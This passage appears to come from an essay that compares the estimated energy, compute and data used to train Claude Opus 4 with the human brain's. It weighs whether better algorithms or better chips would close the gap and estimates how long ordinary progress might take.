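Some researchers still reason from the brain, but they use it to argue that AI could need far less computing power or energy than it uses now. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain learns by a fairly simple method that nobody has worked out yet, and that AI built on it could need far less training compute than today's language models. Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency for a computer of its kind. On his view, engineers have much more room to improve on today's machines than on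 the brain.

Nesov guessed that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on the equivalent of about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's figures for the largest known data centre imply about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so a 90-day training run would use about 3 × 10^14 joules. That is about 15,000 times as much energy as the 2 × 10^10 joules a 20-watt brain uses by age 32.

Better algorithms could reduce the number of operations, but that would close only part of that gap. Nesov's guesses imply a training run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 73 times what a brain computes by age 32 at 10^15 FLOP/s. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from chips using more energy per operation than the brain, and reducing it would take better chips.

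This split depends on which brain figure is right. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it does more computing by age 32 than the training run did, and the whole gap comes from hardware. If it performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the training run used 7,300 times as many operations, and better algorithms could save nearly all of the energy. So anyone who cites the brain as proof that AI could learn with much less compute is relying on one of the lower estimates.

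The gap in data doesn't have this problem, because it comes from counting words. But learning from fewer words might take more compute per word. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 2.5 words per second, a brain performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP for every word it hears, about 100 times what Claude Opus 4 would have used per word in training. A program that learned as the brain does might need thousands of times less text without a similar reduction in compute.

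Critics also reply that evolution shaped the brain before the child began to learn, and that children learn from sight, touch and movement as well as from words. But the genome holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much information a child can inherit through it. The second reply is weakened by the fact that people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any visual data.

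A date is the hardest thing to estimate from the brain. The brain shows that an efficient way of learning exists, but researchers can't infer from it how to find that method or how long the search will take. Patel and Han's results suggest that researchers have made limited progress so far, at least in small models, since most of the savings came from better text.

Ordinary progress might make the discovery unnecessary. At the 3.0-fold yearly gain in Crox's report card, researchers would close a 73-fold gap in compute in about four years without learning anything new about the brain. At the rate Patel and Han measured for model designs and training methods alone, closing the gap would take about 20 years.
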